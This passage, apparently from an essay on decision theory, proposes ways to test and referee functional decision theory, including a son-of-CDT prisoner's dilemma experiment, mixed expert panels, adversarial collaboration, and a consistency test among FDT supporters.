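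A negative result would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because their claim is about how agents should choose, not how trained systems do choose. It would be fairer to test Bensinger's claim about "son of CDT", the rule that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would adopt if it could rewrite itself. An experimenter could build such an agent, copy it before and after the rewrite, and pair the rewritten agent with each copy in a prisoner's dilemma. If Bensinger is right, it will cooperate with the later copy and defect against the earlier one. That would support his account of how causal agents would rewrite themselves, though a causal theorist could accept the result and keep her view of which acts are rational.

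Open Philanthropy's mixed panel had no papers on decision theory to consider. A panel on FDT could have philosophers judge the claim about rational acts, logicians and computer scientists judge the mathematics, and engineers say whether they could use any of it. FDT's supporters would first have to say which of Rice and Manheim's four arguments they were making, so that the panel knew what counted as failure. The panel should report its answers separately, because an average would hide the possibility that FDT is wrong about rationality but useful in design. MIRI's complaint that reviewers need much longer conversations would apply here too.

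In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The nearest FDT has come to this is *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which MacAskill wrote after Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to explore the disagreement between academics and rationalists. MacAskill called the piece sloppier than he would like a philosophy paper to be, warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments, and asked readers to take his criticism as a sign of respect. Even this brief exchange led Demski to withdraw one argument and propose a definition of fairness.

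A more formal version could test MacAskill's charge that FDT is only a promissory note. Critics would write twenty dilemmas, each with two options, including some with predictors who rely on an agent's past choices, predictors who half understand a brain lesion, and AI systems from different developers. Ten supporters of FDT would then separately write down what the theory recommends in each. If they nearly always agreed, the theory would have more content than its formula shows, and the critics would have to explain where the agreement came from. If any two of them agreed only about half the time, as they would by tossing coins, the theory would not yet give advice in those cases. Both sides could accept the result because they would not need to settle whether the advice was rational.

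Referees who specialize in areas closer to alignment were already available when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for philosophers. The AGI-2015 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version of Soares and Fallenstein's paper, which discusses policy selection and logical counterfactuals, two of the ideas behind FDT. As of 2026, ICML's site lists Todorov and colleagues' work on games between systems that can read one another's settings. FDT's supporters would have to show referees like these what the theory lets someone compute or build that the older theories do not.

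Referees from within alignment research could ask whether a paper is useful, which Schwarz's standards leave out. But they may also share the paper's assumptions, which would make acceptance weaker evidence that it is free of errors. An editor could reduce this risk by choosing one referee from inside the field and one from outside. Rice and Manheim did something similar informally. Their paper, which grew out of a blog post, describes an argument without trying to decide who was right. They thanked Bensinger and Shah, who were on opposite sides, for comments on a draft, so both had a chance to correct the description.
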